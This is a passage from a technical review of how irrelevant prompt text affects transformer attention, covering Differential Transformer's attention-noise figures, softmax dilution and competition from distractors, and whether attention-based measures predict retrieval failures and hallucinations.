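| Take absolute values and divide by their sum (0.48) | 0.21 | 0.60 |

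By the first two methods the head looks almost free of noise, and by the third it looks noisier than the ordinary transformer.

Dividing by the sum could account for most of the reported gain in answer attention. If $\lambda$ stayed near 0.8 in the layers that the researchers measured, the division would multiply every weight by five. The differential model's average score of 0.32 would then correspond to an actual weight of 0.064, barely above the ordinary model's 0.05. The subtraction would have removed noise while adding little attention to the answer. The ratio of noise to answer attention would still differ greatly between the models, because dividing both numbers by the same amount doesn't change their ratio.

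A later design gives some reason to think that rescaling isn't the full explanation. Cang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DINT Transformer*, also object that differential weights don't sum to 1, and they add a term that restores the sum. They report that their model gives attention of 0.35 to 0.45 to the answer. If the weights sum to 1, dividing by a small sum can't produce those figures, though negative weights could still inflate them. Their paper isn't an independent replication of the original result, because its attention figures for the ordinary and differential models match the originals in every digit.

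### What the negative weights do

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) looked at negative weights directly. The original model wasn't publicly available, so they trained a smaller, 0.4-billion-parameter model on about 30 billion tokens. They found that the smaller model's two attention maps were similar overall but agreed less on the tokens with the most attention. This supports the original explanation, since subtracting the maps should remove what they share and keep the strongest signals.

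But they also found that the differential model gave negative weights to a substantial fraction of the context. Except in the lowest layers, it had fewer weights near zero than an ordinary transformer, and its entropy was higher when they computed it from absolute values. The absolute weights matched an ordinary Llama model's weights better than the signed ones did. So the differential model still responds to many of the tokens that an ordinary model attends to, in some cases with the opposite sign. A total noise of 0.01 could mean that irrelevant tokens have almost no weight, or that large positive and negative weights cancel out.

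A negative weight makes the head subtract the token's value vector from its output, which isn't necessarily harmful. In one of Kong and colleagues' examples, the model has to name the person who receives something from John, and it gives "John" a negative weight. This probably helps it avoid the wrong name. A head could use the irrelevant sentences about other cities in the same way to get the right answer. It would be misleading to count such weights as noise or to let them cancel the positive weights on other irrelevant tokens.

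The rescaling of each head's output also complicates the comparison. *Differential Transformer V2* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by four of the original researchers, explains that it can magnify weak outputs. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens with unrelated value vectors, its output is about 90 times smaller than a single value vector, and the rescaling multiplies it by about 90. The new version omits this step because it made large training runs unstable. In the original model, the small total weight of a differential head therefore doesn't mean that the head has little effect. Only the proportions among its weights matter, whereas in an ordinary head their absolute size matters too.

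### Details missing from the measurement

Neither the main text of *Differential Transformer* nor its appendices give the following details of the attention measurement:

- which layers and heads the researchers used, and whether they averaged over all of them
- whether they read the attention at the last prompt token or while the model was writing the number
- how long the prompts were and how many city sentences they contained
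- whether the sentences about other cities counted as noise
- how they treated attention sinks and negative weights

The slides for the researchers' conference talk don't supply them either.

Prompt length alone changes what the figures mean. If the answer sentence has 15 tokens, a weight of 0.03 is eight times what it would get if attention were spread evenly over a 4,000-token prompt, and 128 times for a 64,000-token prompt. The ordinary model would look mildly focused in the first case and very focused in the second.

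The figures also leave much of the attention unaccounted for. The ordinary model's answer attention and noise add up to between 0.54 and 0.58, and the rest presumably went to an attention sink, the question and perhaps the other city sentences. The differential model's add up to between 0.28 and 0.41, so if its normalized scores sum to 1, most of its attention went to tokens in neither category. If those tokens include the other city sentences, the noise figures leave out the text most likely to cause a wrong answer.

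The low figures for ordinary models have some independent support. Kong and colleagues report that a pretrained Llama model gave the answer 0.04 to 0.08 of its attention, depending on depth. However, they estimated which weights would best reproduce each head's output instead of reading the attention weights directly, using a method they designed for a modified version of Llama. In a 4,000-token prompt with value vectors of 128 numbers, the output provides only 128 equations for 4,000 unknown weights, so many sets of weights would fit equally well.

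Other researchers use similar measures. *LUCID* (2026), for example, uses the average attention weight on the hidden sentences as evidence that a newer design reduces attention noise.

### Hallucinations and other gains

The researchers also tested whether the differential model makes fewer errors when the correct facts are in its prompt. GPT-4o compared each output with reference answers and judged whether it was accurate and free of hallucinations. The table gives the share of each dataset's 100 outputs that passed.

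| Dataset | Task | Ordinary | Differential |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Summarization | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| CNN/DM | Summarization | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| MultiNews | Summarization | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Qasper | Questions on one document | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| HotpotQA | Questions on several documents | 0.36 | 0.46 |
| 2WikiMQA | Questions on several documents | 0.29 | 0.36 |

With 100 samples, chance could explain most of these gaps individually, but it is very unlikely to explain the overall rise from 0.35 to 0.46. The researchers suggest that the gain "possibly" comes from better focus on the essential information, but this is a guess because they report no attention figures for these tasks. The differential model also failed on more than half of the outputs. If its attention noise here was as low as in the city test, most of its remaining errors had other causes.

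The differential model's architecture seems to help specifically with using the prompt, rather than just making the model better overall. The model does reach the same prediction loss as an ordinary transformer with about 65% of the parameters or training data. But on general benchmarks without examples in the prompt, it averaged 56.2 against the ordinary transformer's 55.4, a difference far too small to explain the 30-point gap in finding city numbers. On four classification tasks that it had to learn from examples in the prompt, its advantage was 5.2 to 21.6 points.

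That still doesn't show that lower attention noise is the reason. The researchers measured the loss of their 1.4-billion-parameter models separately on tokens that complete a phrase seen earlier in the text and on all other tokens. Differential attention lowered the loss by 0.018 on the repeated phrases and by 0.025 on the other tokens, although the proportional improvement was larger on the repeated phrases (2% against 0.8%). Kong and colleagues also found that differential heads are less redundant and that the learned $\lambda$ makes training more stable, and either of these could improve retrieval.

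## Why does irrelevant text take attention from the answer?

The softmax divides by a sum over the whole prompt, so irrelevant text can lower answer attention without changing the evidence's score. This can happen through dilution, where many low-scoring tokens add up to a large sum, or through competition, where a few tokens score close to the evidence and each gets a similar share of attention to it.

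Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 8 and every filler token scores 0. The evidence then adds $e^8 \approx 2{,}981$ to the sum, and each filler token adds 1.

| Rest of the prompt | Sum of the exponentials | Answer attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 filler tokens | 3,981 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 filler tokens | 12,981 | 0.23 |
| 30,000 filler tokens | 32,981 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 filler tokens and three rivals that score 8 | 12,924 | 0.23 |

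Three equal-scoring rivals cost the evidence as much attention as 9,000 extra filler tokens.

Real prompts usually contain both kinds of text. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, combine them in one formula. If a share $p$ of the distractor tokens is on the question's topic and the rest is filler, then, leaving out the question and instructions,

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{T_d}{T_g}\left[(1-p)\,e^{-\Delta_e} + p\,e^{-\Delta_h}\right]}$$

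Here $T_g$ and $T_d$ are the numbers of tokens in the correct passage and in the distractors, and $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are the correct passage's lead in score over filler and over on-topic passages. (The published version omits $T_g$, which makes answer attention look lower than these leads imply.)

In the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B, the correct passage had a lead of 7 to 10 over repeated filler sentences but only 2 to 3 over on-topic Wikipedia passages. The two leads differed by 5.83 on average, so one on-topic token took as much attention as about 340 filler tokens. As an example, a correct passage of 125 tokens might appear among 128,000 distractor tokens, with a lead of 8.5 over filler and 2.5 over on-topic text. The formula then gives an answer attention of 0.83 when all the distractors are filler, 0.10 when a tenth of them are on topic, and 0.01 when all of them are.

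Accuracy fell in a similar pattern, though less steeply. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B, the first tenth of on-topic text caused 58% of the total drop. The formula is approximate because it uses each passage's average score. The softmax takes exponentials before adding, so a passage with one very high-scoring token gets more attention than the formula predicts.

### Dilution in long prompts

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that dilution must eventually weaken every softmax head that attends to the whole text. If the highest and lowest scores in a text of $n$ tokens differ by at most $\delta$, then every attention weight lies between two limits:

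$$\frac{1}{n}e^{-\delta} \le a_{ij} \le \frac{1}{n}e^{\delta}$$

If $\delta$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, both limits shrink towards zero, so no token can keep a constant share. To apply this to a whole transformer, they assume that the tokens come from a finite vocabulary and that each layer is a continuous function. These two conditions keep the scores within fixed limits however long the text is. They also assume a temperature above zero. (The temperature is a number that divides the scores before the softmax, and at zero the highest-scoring token would get all the weight.)

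The length at which dilution becomes serious depends on the spread $\delta$. Veličković and colleagues measured $\delta$ on a code file of about 4,000 tokens and found an average of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B. At that length, a head with an average spread can give a single token at most 7% of its attention. But the largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.8. If all the other tokens had the lowest score, that head could still give half its attention to one token among 2.6 million. In Gemma 7B the largest spread was 32.7, which raises the limit to more than 100 trillion tokens. The theorem therefore doesn't show that current prompts are long enough to cause serious dilution in the heads that matter. These spreads may also overstate how large a lead an ordinary token can have, since the top-scoring token could be an attention sink.

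The same researchers trained a small network with one attention head to find the largest item in lists of up to 16 items. It got 98.6% right with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384. They present this as an effect of dilution, but competition probably contributed, because they drew the longer lists from the same range of values and those lists therefore contained more items close to the maximum. Making the softmax sharper raised the last two scores only to 57.7% and 14.0%.

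Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, calculated how large a lead the evidence needs. To be sure of a weight of $1-\varepsilon$ against $n$ distractors, it must outscore each of them by

$$\log\frac{n(1-\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}$$

For the answer to get a weight of 0.75, its score must lead the distractors' scores by 8.0 with 1,000 distractors and by 11.4 with 30,000. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the prompt's length, which suggests multiplying all scores by a factor that grows in the same way. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*, found that the critical factor in a simplified model is $\log n$, where $n$ is the prompt's length. A factor that is too small makes the tokens all alike, and one that is too large stops them from exchanging information. Hayase and Karakida (2026),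 in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain that other analyses arrive at factors from $\sqrt{\log n}$ to $(\log n)^2$ because the right factor depends on how many tokens score close to the top.

Scaling the scores works much better against dilution than against competition. In the opening example, multiplying every score by 1.5 raises the evidence's score from 8 to 12. Its weight among 30,000 filler tokens rises from 0.09 to 0.84. Against three equal-scoring rivals, its weight rises only from 0.23 to 0.25, and no factor can raise it above 0.25, because the rivals' scores grow by the same amount.

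### Competition from the highest-scoring distractor

Distractors don't have to match the evidence by design. If their scores vary at random, a longer prompt is more likely to contain one that scores very high. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, turn this idea into a limit on accuracy. Their theorem rests on three assumptions:

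- One item holds the evidence, and its score is never higher than $\gamma$.
- There are $N$ distractors, whose scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
- When answer attention is below a threshold $\rho$, the model is right with a probability of at most $a_0$, which could be the accuracy of a blind guess.

They call $N$ the effective number of distractors. It counts only text that has a real chance of scoring near the evidence, so it can be far smaller than the number of tokens. Under these assumptions, accuracy $A_N$ has the limit

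$$A_N \le a_0 + (1-a_0)\left[\Phi\left(\frac{b}{\sigma}\right)\right]^N, \qquad b = \gamma + \tau\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

A single distractor with a score of $b$ pushes the evidence's weight down to $\rho$, even if the rest of the prompt is empty. The evidence can therefore keep enough attention only if all $N$ distractors score below $b$. Each does so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)$, and because the scores are independent, they all do so with probability $\Phi(b/\sigma)^N$. Since $\Phi(b/\sigma)$ is less than 1, this probability shrinks towards zero as $N$ grows, and the limit on accuracy falls to $a_0$.

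For example, if $\sigma = \tau = 1$, $\rho = 0.5$, $a_0 = 0$ and the evidence has a score of 3, accuracy is at most 87% with 100 distractors, 26% with 1,000 and almost zero with 10,000.

To avoid this decline, the evidence's score has to keep up with the highest distractor score. Among $N$ normal scores, the number that exceed $x$ standard deviations is roughly $N e^{-x^2/2}$, which is about one when $x = \sqrt{2\log N}$. So the evidence needs a score of at least

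$$\gamma \ge \sigma\sqrt{2\log N} + \text{a bounded term}$$

This grows slowly, because very high scores are rare in a normal distribution. The main term is 3.0 standard deviations for 100 distractors, 3.7 for 1,000 and 5.3 for a million.

Meeting this condition doesn't guarantee success. The proof considers only the highest-scoring distractor. Ghaffari and colleagues mention that the combined weight of the others can also cause failure, but they leave this out of the theorem. In the example, the combined weight is the more serious problem. A thousand distractors add about 1,650 to the softmax sum and the evidence adds 20, so the evidence gets only about 1% of the attention. To get half, it would need a score of about 7.4, twice the theorem's 3.7.

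*Beyond Multiplicity Correction* (Park, 2026) gives formulas for a similar model that show which route matters more. At a temperature of 1, the score that the evidence needs depends on the combined weight of the many distractors when the standard deviation $\sigma$ is below $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and on the few highest-scoring distractors when $\sigma$ is above it. With 1,000 distractors, the threshold is a standard deviation of 3.7.

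Park also drops the assumption that scores are independent, which is doubtful for sentences on the same subject. If the number of distractors stays the same and their scores become more alike within groups, the expected logarithm of their total weight falls. Adding copies of a distractor raises it, because each copy adds to the total. The effect of repetitive text therefore depends on whether it replaces other text or makes the prompt longer.

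### Do real attention weights fit the theorem?

Ghaffari and colleagues tested the assumptions on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B. They hid a sentence with a secret code among 20, 50 or 100 distractor sentences and ran ten trials at each size. For every head, they added up the attention weights on each distractor sentence, took the logarithm, and rescaled the results to a common centre and spread. The logarithm would give a single token's score apart from a constant, but it is only a proxy for a whole sentence because it combines the scores of several tokens.

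The results did not follow a normal distribution. As sentences were added, excess kurtosis, a measure of extreme values that is zero for a normal distribution, rose from 2.7 to 9.1 in Gemma but fell from 2.3 to 0.9 in Llama. With 100 distractors, the scores in both models also failed a test of independence.

The highest distractor scores were still mostly near the predicted size. The last column of the table gives the exact average of the highest score among $N$ normally distributed scores, which is lower than $\sqrt{2\log N}$ when $N$ is this small.

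| Distractor sentences | $\sqrt{2\log N}$ | Gemma's average maximum | Llama's average maximum | Exact average for normal scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

Llama's maxima are 93% to 97% of the predicted values, partly because two errors nearly cancel. The formula overshoots for small $N$, and the real maxima are about a fifth higher than normally distributed scores would produce. The prediction also changes only from 2.4 to 3.0 over this range, which is too little to confirm how fast the maximum grows.

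### Filler and decoys

Gemma found the code in all 30 of these trials, even though its attention weights differed more from the assumed distribution as the prompt grew. Ghaffari and colleagues then tested Gemma with 100, 200 and 400 generic filler sentences, up to about 5,400 tokens, and it still answered every prompt correctly.

The wording of the distractors mattered far more than how many there were. Sentences that gave a code under another label, such as "backup code", did no harm. When every distractor was a copy of the evidence sentence with only the number changed, accuracy was between 0% and 7%, whether there were 20 distractors or 100.

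Next they used 50 distractors in every trial and varied how many were such decoys, with 15 trials for each number of decoys. The last column shows how often a random choice among the codes in the prompt would be right.

| Decoys | Gemma's accuracy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
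| 20 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 35 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

The two columns are close, given that one trial changes a score by 0.07. These decoys are rival statements, so even a perfect reader could only guess. The steep fall fits competition for attention, since $k$ rivals with the same attention score as the evidence would leave the evidence a share of $1/(k+1)$. But picking one of the codes at random would produce the same curve. The team did not record attention in these runs, so the results don't show whether attention caused the errors.

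Another of their experiments is fairer because the question has only one right answer. They gave models 300 records, about 20,000 tokens in all, and asked about one of them, for example which castle belongs to Stannis Baratheon. When the other records were unrelated, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 made no errors. When the other records had the same format and named other characters' castles, Claude's accuracy fell to 89% and GPT-4.1's to 97%. Only Claude's drop was statistically significant, but it amounts to four errors in 36 answers, and about a third of Claude's calls across the experiment were lost to technical failures. In both of its errors, GPT-4.1 cited the correct record but gave the wrong castle, so in those cases at least, it had found the evidence and failed to use it.

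So confusable distractors do some harm even when they don't contradict the evidence, but far less than rivals do. Liu found the same contrast in a much larger study of small models.

### Why total attention noise is ambiguous

The same total attention noise can come from many filler tokens that each get little weight, which is harmless, or from even one strong rival, which is dangerous. In the opening example, the evidence gets 0.23 of the attention both in the prompt with 10,000 filler tokens and in the prompt with three rivals and 1,000 filler tokens. In the first prompt, attention noise is 0.77, but the evidence has about 3,000 times the weight of any other token, so a head that copies from its highest-weighted token would still copy the right one. In the second prompt, each rival has as much weight as the evidence. If rivals count separately from noise, the second prompt has a noise of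 only 0.08, even though the model is much more likely to answer it wrongly.

A high total weight on irrelevant text is therefore a weak sign of distraction, especially in a long prompt, where it may only reflect the number of tokens. It helps to report whether the evidence has the highest weight in the head and how its weight compares with the strongest distractor's. Dilution alone lowers the evidence's weight but not its rank, whereas competition can also lower its rank.

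Even ordinary background text competes for attention by that test. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) kept one supporting fact fixed and added up to 4,000 tokens of background. The fact's tokens received less attention and ranked lower, so some background tokens must have overtaken them. The probability of the right answer relative to five other candidates fell on average in all four models.

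### Prompts of up to a million tokens

Ghaffari and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 100 questions that each require two supporting paragraphs. They added paragraphs from a pool of 3,700 to make prompts of between 4,000 and 512,000 tokens, using the same questions at each length. The model answered 66% correctly at 4,000 tokens, 65% at 32,000 and 57% at 512,000. Each question kept its original eight distractors, so the decline came from the added text. Dilution could explain the decline, but a pool that large is also likely to contain some paragraphs that resemble the evidence.

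They then used a keyword search to select 16 paragraphs for each question. With the longest prompts, the search kept both supporting paragraphs for 79 questions. GPT-4.1 answered 56 of these correctly from the selected paragraphs and 47 from the full prompt. Over all 100 questions, the search raised the score by only two points, because it had removed needed evidence for the other 21.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, report a much steeper decline and attribute it to dilution. They trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a search query. Its accuracy fell from 95.8% with 500 documents in the prompt to 0.2% with 10,000 (about a million tokens). In one layer, the correct document's share of the attention output fell from 91% to 1%. The accuracy of Gemini-3-flash, which had no special training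 for the task, fell from 95.0% to 16.2%.

Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the correct document also fell in the ranking. When the researchers ranked documents by their highest scores, summed over the heads in that layer, the correct document came first for 98% of queries with 500 documents and for none with 10,000. In the larger collection, it competed with 24 similar but wrong documents for each query, compared with about one for every four queries in the smaller collection. The correct document's own score also fell, which neither dilution nor competition explains. Training the model with scores multiplied by a factor that grows with $\log N$ raised its accuracy on 10,000 documents to about 17%.

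Gao and colleagues ran an experiment that is hard to explain by attention shares alone. They shortened prompts from 131,000 tokens to 47,000 by removing either on-topic distractors or random Wikipedia passages, and accuracy rose by nearly the same amount either way. Removing distractors cut the on-topic text from about 105,000 tokens to 21,000, which should raise answer attention several times over. Removing random passages left about 26,000 on-topic tokens in place, so answer attention should have risen much less, unless random passages draw almost as much attention as on-topic ones. Shorter prompts may therefore help for reasons that have little to do with how much attention the removed text was taking.

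## Does answer attention predict when a model will fail?

Answer attention partly predicts failure in simple retrieval tests. Liu measured answer attention and loss in 126,473 trials and found that answer attention explains 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while prompt length explains 2% to 8%. But nearly all the large losses came from prompts that contained contradictions. When the added text was merely irrelevant, the models rarely failed, and answer attention explained at most a tenth of the remaining variation in loss. There is also strong evidence that models can fail without any attention noise.

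### Liu's experiment

Each prompt states a secret code, such as the river's, in one sentence at a random depth, and ends by asking for it. The loss again compares the probability of the correct code with its probability when there is no added text. Every trial has four versions:

- short: the evidence and the question alone
- neutral: filler made of random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence
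- competing: statements in the form of the evidence, each giving a code for one of 51 nouns
- masked: filler that later tokens can't attend to, although it still takes up positions in the prompt

The nouns in the competing statements are random, so some statements give the river a different code. A prompt has on average 0.8 of these rivals at 512 tokens, 3.2 at 2,048 tokens, and about 50 at 32,768 tokens. Every competing prompt of 4,096 tokens or more has at least one.

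Liu measures answer attention from the last token of the question, in the eight heads that attend most to the evidence in the short version. Choosing the heads this way biases $a^*$ downwards in every longer version, so the bias can't easily explain why some longer versions have higher losses than others.

Neutral filler did almost no harm. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the median loss never exceeded 0.006 between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, and accuracy stayed at 96% or more. OLMo-2-1B was the only model that did much worse, with a loss of 0.57 and an accuracy of 91% at 2,048 tokens. When competing statements replaced the filler, Qwen2.5-1.5B's median loss rose to 2.8 at 8,000 tokens and 4.8 at 32,000, and its accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. These accuracies are better than they look, because the river has about 51 different codes in the longest prompts and a random choice among them would be right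 2% of the time.

### How much answer attention explains

Liu fits a straight line for each model,

$$\Delta \approx c + b\,\log\frac{1}{a^*},$$

where $\Delta$ is the loss and $c$ and $b$ are constants, and a separate line with the logarithm of the prompt's length in place of $\log(1/a^*)$. The table gives the share of the variance in loss that each line explains, for prompts of 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens. The last two columns compare the average loss in prompts with and without a rival statement.

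| Model | Trials | Explained by answer attention | Explained by length | Mean loss, no rival | Mean loss, at least one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32,318 | 35% | 3% | 0.18 | 1.81 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40,632 | 58% | 5% | 0.02 | 2.24 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 9,325 | 41% | 7% | 0.02 | 1.38 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 42,005 | 35% | 2% | 0.06 | 2.80 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2,193 | 45% | 8% | 0.34 | 3.24 |

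Answer attention also predicts failure among prompts with the same length and evidence depth, so the position of the evidence doesn't fully explain the relation.

If the probability of the right answer were proportional to answer attention, the slope $b$ would be 1. It is 1.40 for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 2.22 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.97 for OLMo-2-1B. With a slope of 2.22, halving answer attention cuts the probability of the right answer to about a fifth. (The slopes aren't strictly comparable, because the models split a four-digit code into different numbers of tokens.)

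The straight line is only a rough fit, though. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the loss stays near zero until $a^*$ falls to about 0.35, roughly half its value in the short prompt, and then climbs steeply. The climb may start there because that is about the point where a single rival would overtake the evidence. Suppose the evidence has a weight of 0.70 in the short prompt and everything else has 0.30. Adding one rival with the same score as the evidence gives each a weight of $0.70/1.70 = 0.41$. For the evidence to fall to 0.35, the rival has to reach 0.50. If this explains the threshold, neutral filler could push $a^*$ below 0.35 without causing a failure. Liu found that other models have different thresholds, so 0.35 is not a general warning level.

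The relation is weaker in longer prompts but doesn't disappear. Between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, answer attention explains 32% of the variance on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 33% on Llama-3.2-3B, while prompt length explains only 2% and 3%. Liu's plot of this range for Qwen2.5-1.5B shows 4,500 trials, all with competing statements. If the 32% comes from the same trials, answer attention must reflect more than the number of competing statements, because that number grows in proportion to length, and length explains only 2% of the variance.

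### Prediction or readout?

Answer attention may simply reflect which code the model is about to give. Liu measures attention at the same token from which the model predicts the start of the code, and a head that copies a code attends to that code. If the model picks a rival's code, the evidence will therefore get less attention almost automatically.

The losses fit this picture. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, a single rival raises the mean loss from 0.03 to 1.37. A model that chose one of the two codes by tossing a coin, and gave its choice a probability of 93%, would have a mean loss of

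$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(-\log 0.93 - \log 0.07\right) \approx 1.37.$$

In such a model, answer attention could reflect whether the model happened to answer correctly, without causing that outcome or predicting it beforehand.

Liu interprets the results as showing that rivals cause failures by drawing attention away from the evidence. This fits the finding that adding the number of rivals to a prediction based on $a^*$ explains at most four more percentage points of the variance. But the same would be true if other parts of the model determined the choice and attention only reflected it. Liu changed nothing inside the models and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal. The paper also doesn't report how much variance the number of rivals explains by itself, so it's unclear how much measuring attention adds beyond checking the prompt for contradictions.

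### Prompts without a rival

In prompts without rivals, answer attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variance. This is weak evidence against attention as a predictor, because accuracy in these prompts was between 97% and 100%, so there were few failures to predict. The number of added statements about other nouns, which ranged from zero to five, explained less than 0.3% of the variance.

The experiment's main finding about distraction, as opposed to contradiction, is therefore that small models can ignore irrelevant text when they only have to copy a number. It covers one synthetic task and models of at most 3 billion parameters. The competing prompts of 4,096 tokens or more always contain a rival, so Liu couldn't measure the effect of statements about other nouns at those lengths. A fairer test of attention needs tasks on which irrelevant text causes many errors.

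### Attention to distractors in wrong answers

Lee and colleagues found many such tasks. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, draws on eleven datasets covering questions about documents, reasoning, alignment and tool use. It has 2,766 items, each in four settings: no added text, a random document, a random chat history, and a "hard negative", which is a passage that a language model wrote to fit the question without helping to answer it. The table gives average scores.

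| Model | No added text | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

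These averages exaggerate the losses somewhat because they are harmonic means, which fall sharply when a single score gets close to zero. The distilled Llama model's 81% drop comes largely from one tool-use test, where its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With ordinary averages, its score falls from 48.5 to 26.8, or 45%, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's loss from hard negatives is 29% instead of 38%. Some of the hard negatives may also contradict the correct answer, since the filtering that Lee and colleagues describe was meant to remove passages that help. Random documents are unlikely to contradict it, yet they lowered the scores of six of the seven models by 8% to 25% in the published averages.

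To see whether attention plays a part, the team ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on a separate set of simple arithmetic problems with misleading additions. One problem begins "You have a cat and a dog", and the added sentence gives a 46% probability that the animals have certain weights. The team then compared the model's attention to the added text in right and wrong answers. Strong attention to the added text was far more common in the wrong answers.

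One would expect this pattern if attention noise caused the errors, but Lee and colleagues caution that a model may attend to a distractor to identify it and disregard it. High attention to irrelevant text can then be part of a correct solution. The difference between the two groups of answers also doesn't show how many individual errors one could catch, and Lee and colleagues don't specify in the main text which layers and heads they used for the comparison.

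Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, pose a further problem. If a model writes three paragraphs working with the cat's weight, its heads will attend to the sentence about the cat's weight as it writes them. The attention then results from reasoning that anyone can read in the output. Other results in the same paper make this plausible. The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were, whereas longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning. When models were trained with an extra reward for picking out the useful information in the prompt, fewer chains of thought went astray and accuracy rose. Checking the written reasoning for uses of the distractor might therefore reveal much of what attention does.

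### Detectors that use attention

Answer attention is hard to use in practice, because somebody has to mark the evidence first. Researchers who want to catch errors in ordinary summaries and answers have built detectors that need no marks. An early one came from Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*. For each head, they compare the average weight on a token of the prompt with the average weight on a token that the model has already written:

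$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar a_{\text{prompt}}}{\bar a_{\text{prompt}} + \bar a_{\text{new}}}$$

Suppose a 500-token article gets a total weight of 0.80 and the 50 tokens written so far get 0.20. The average weights per token are 0.0016 and 0.0040, so the ratio is 0.0016 / (0.0016 + 0.0040), or about 0.29, even though most of the attention goes to the article. A simple classifier takes the ratios of all 1,024 heads of Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over a passage, and estimates whether the article supports the passage. The training labels came from GPT-4o.

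Detection researchers usually report AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct passage. Guessing gives 50%. Chuang and colleagues trained a detector that uses attention ratios on question answering and tested it on summaries, with the start and end of each passage marked in advance. It reached 85.3%, against 83.6% for a similar classifier that read the model's internal vectors at layer 28. When both were trained on summaries and tested on question answering, the vector classifier did better, with 84.7% against 82.0%. On unmarked text cut into chunks of eight tokens, the attention detector did better on a new task (66% against 58%), but the vector classifier did better on the task used for training (about 96% against 86%).

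Later comparisons are less favourable. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) used the same generated texts but kept any text from appearing in both the training and test sets, and scored single tokens instead of passages. Lookback Lens then reached 72% on questions and 74% on summaries after tuning. The paper's own detector, which treats tokens as points in a network and attention weights as the links between them, reached about 75% on both. A detector based on the probabilities that the model gave to its own words did no better than 50% on questions and 54% on summaries. Attention contains information about errors here, but the paper's much more elaborate detector gained only one to three points over Lookback Lens.

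The signal also depends on the model. Head 13 of layer 30 may do different things in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. In *LEMON*, Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues (2026) compared the lookback ratios of heads in the same positions in these two models, for the same hallucinated token, and found a correlation of 0.04. They then trained detectors on five models and tested them on a sixth. Lookback Lens averaged 51.5%, close to guessing, while a detector designed to ignore the order of the heads averaged 69.4% using both attention and word probabilities. That detector scored 65.6% without word probabilities and 64.5% without attention, so the two signals were about equally useful on an unfamiliar model and slightly more useful together.

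None of these detectors tests whether a model is distracted by part of its prompt. The lookback ratio treats the prompt as one block, so a model that copies a wrong code from a rival statement would have as high a ratio as one that copies the right code. The ratio can detect when a model relies on its own earlier words instead of the article. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* suggests that the ratio falls when tokens in the response become attention sinks and take weight from the prompt. The researchers' detector used only the largest average weights that tokens received in each head, regardless of which tokens they were, and it outperformed other attention-based detectors in most of their tests on four models and seven datasets. They too say that the association doesn't establish a cause.

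An attention-based detector can work even without measuring the attention of the model that made the error. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) describes small Qwen3 models that read a text and a larger model's finished answer, and detect hallucinations from statistics of their own attention. The small models have no access to what happened inside the larger model, so their success must come from the relation between the text and the answer. A good attention-based detector is therefore weak evidence that the attention it measures contributed to the error.

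### Errors without any attention noise

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found that blocking a model's attention to irrelevant text did not prevent errors. This suggests that attention to the irrelevant text was not causing them.

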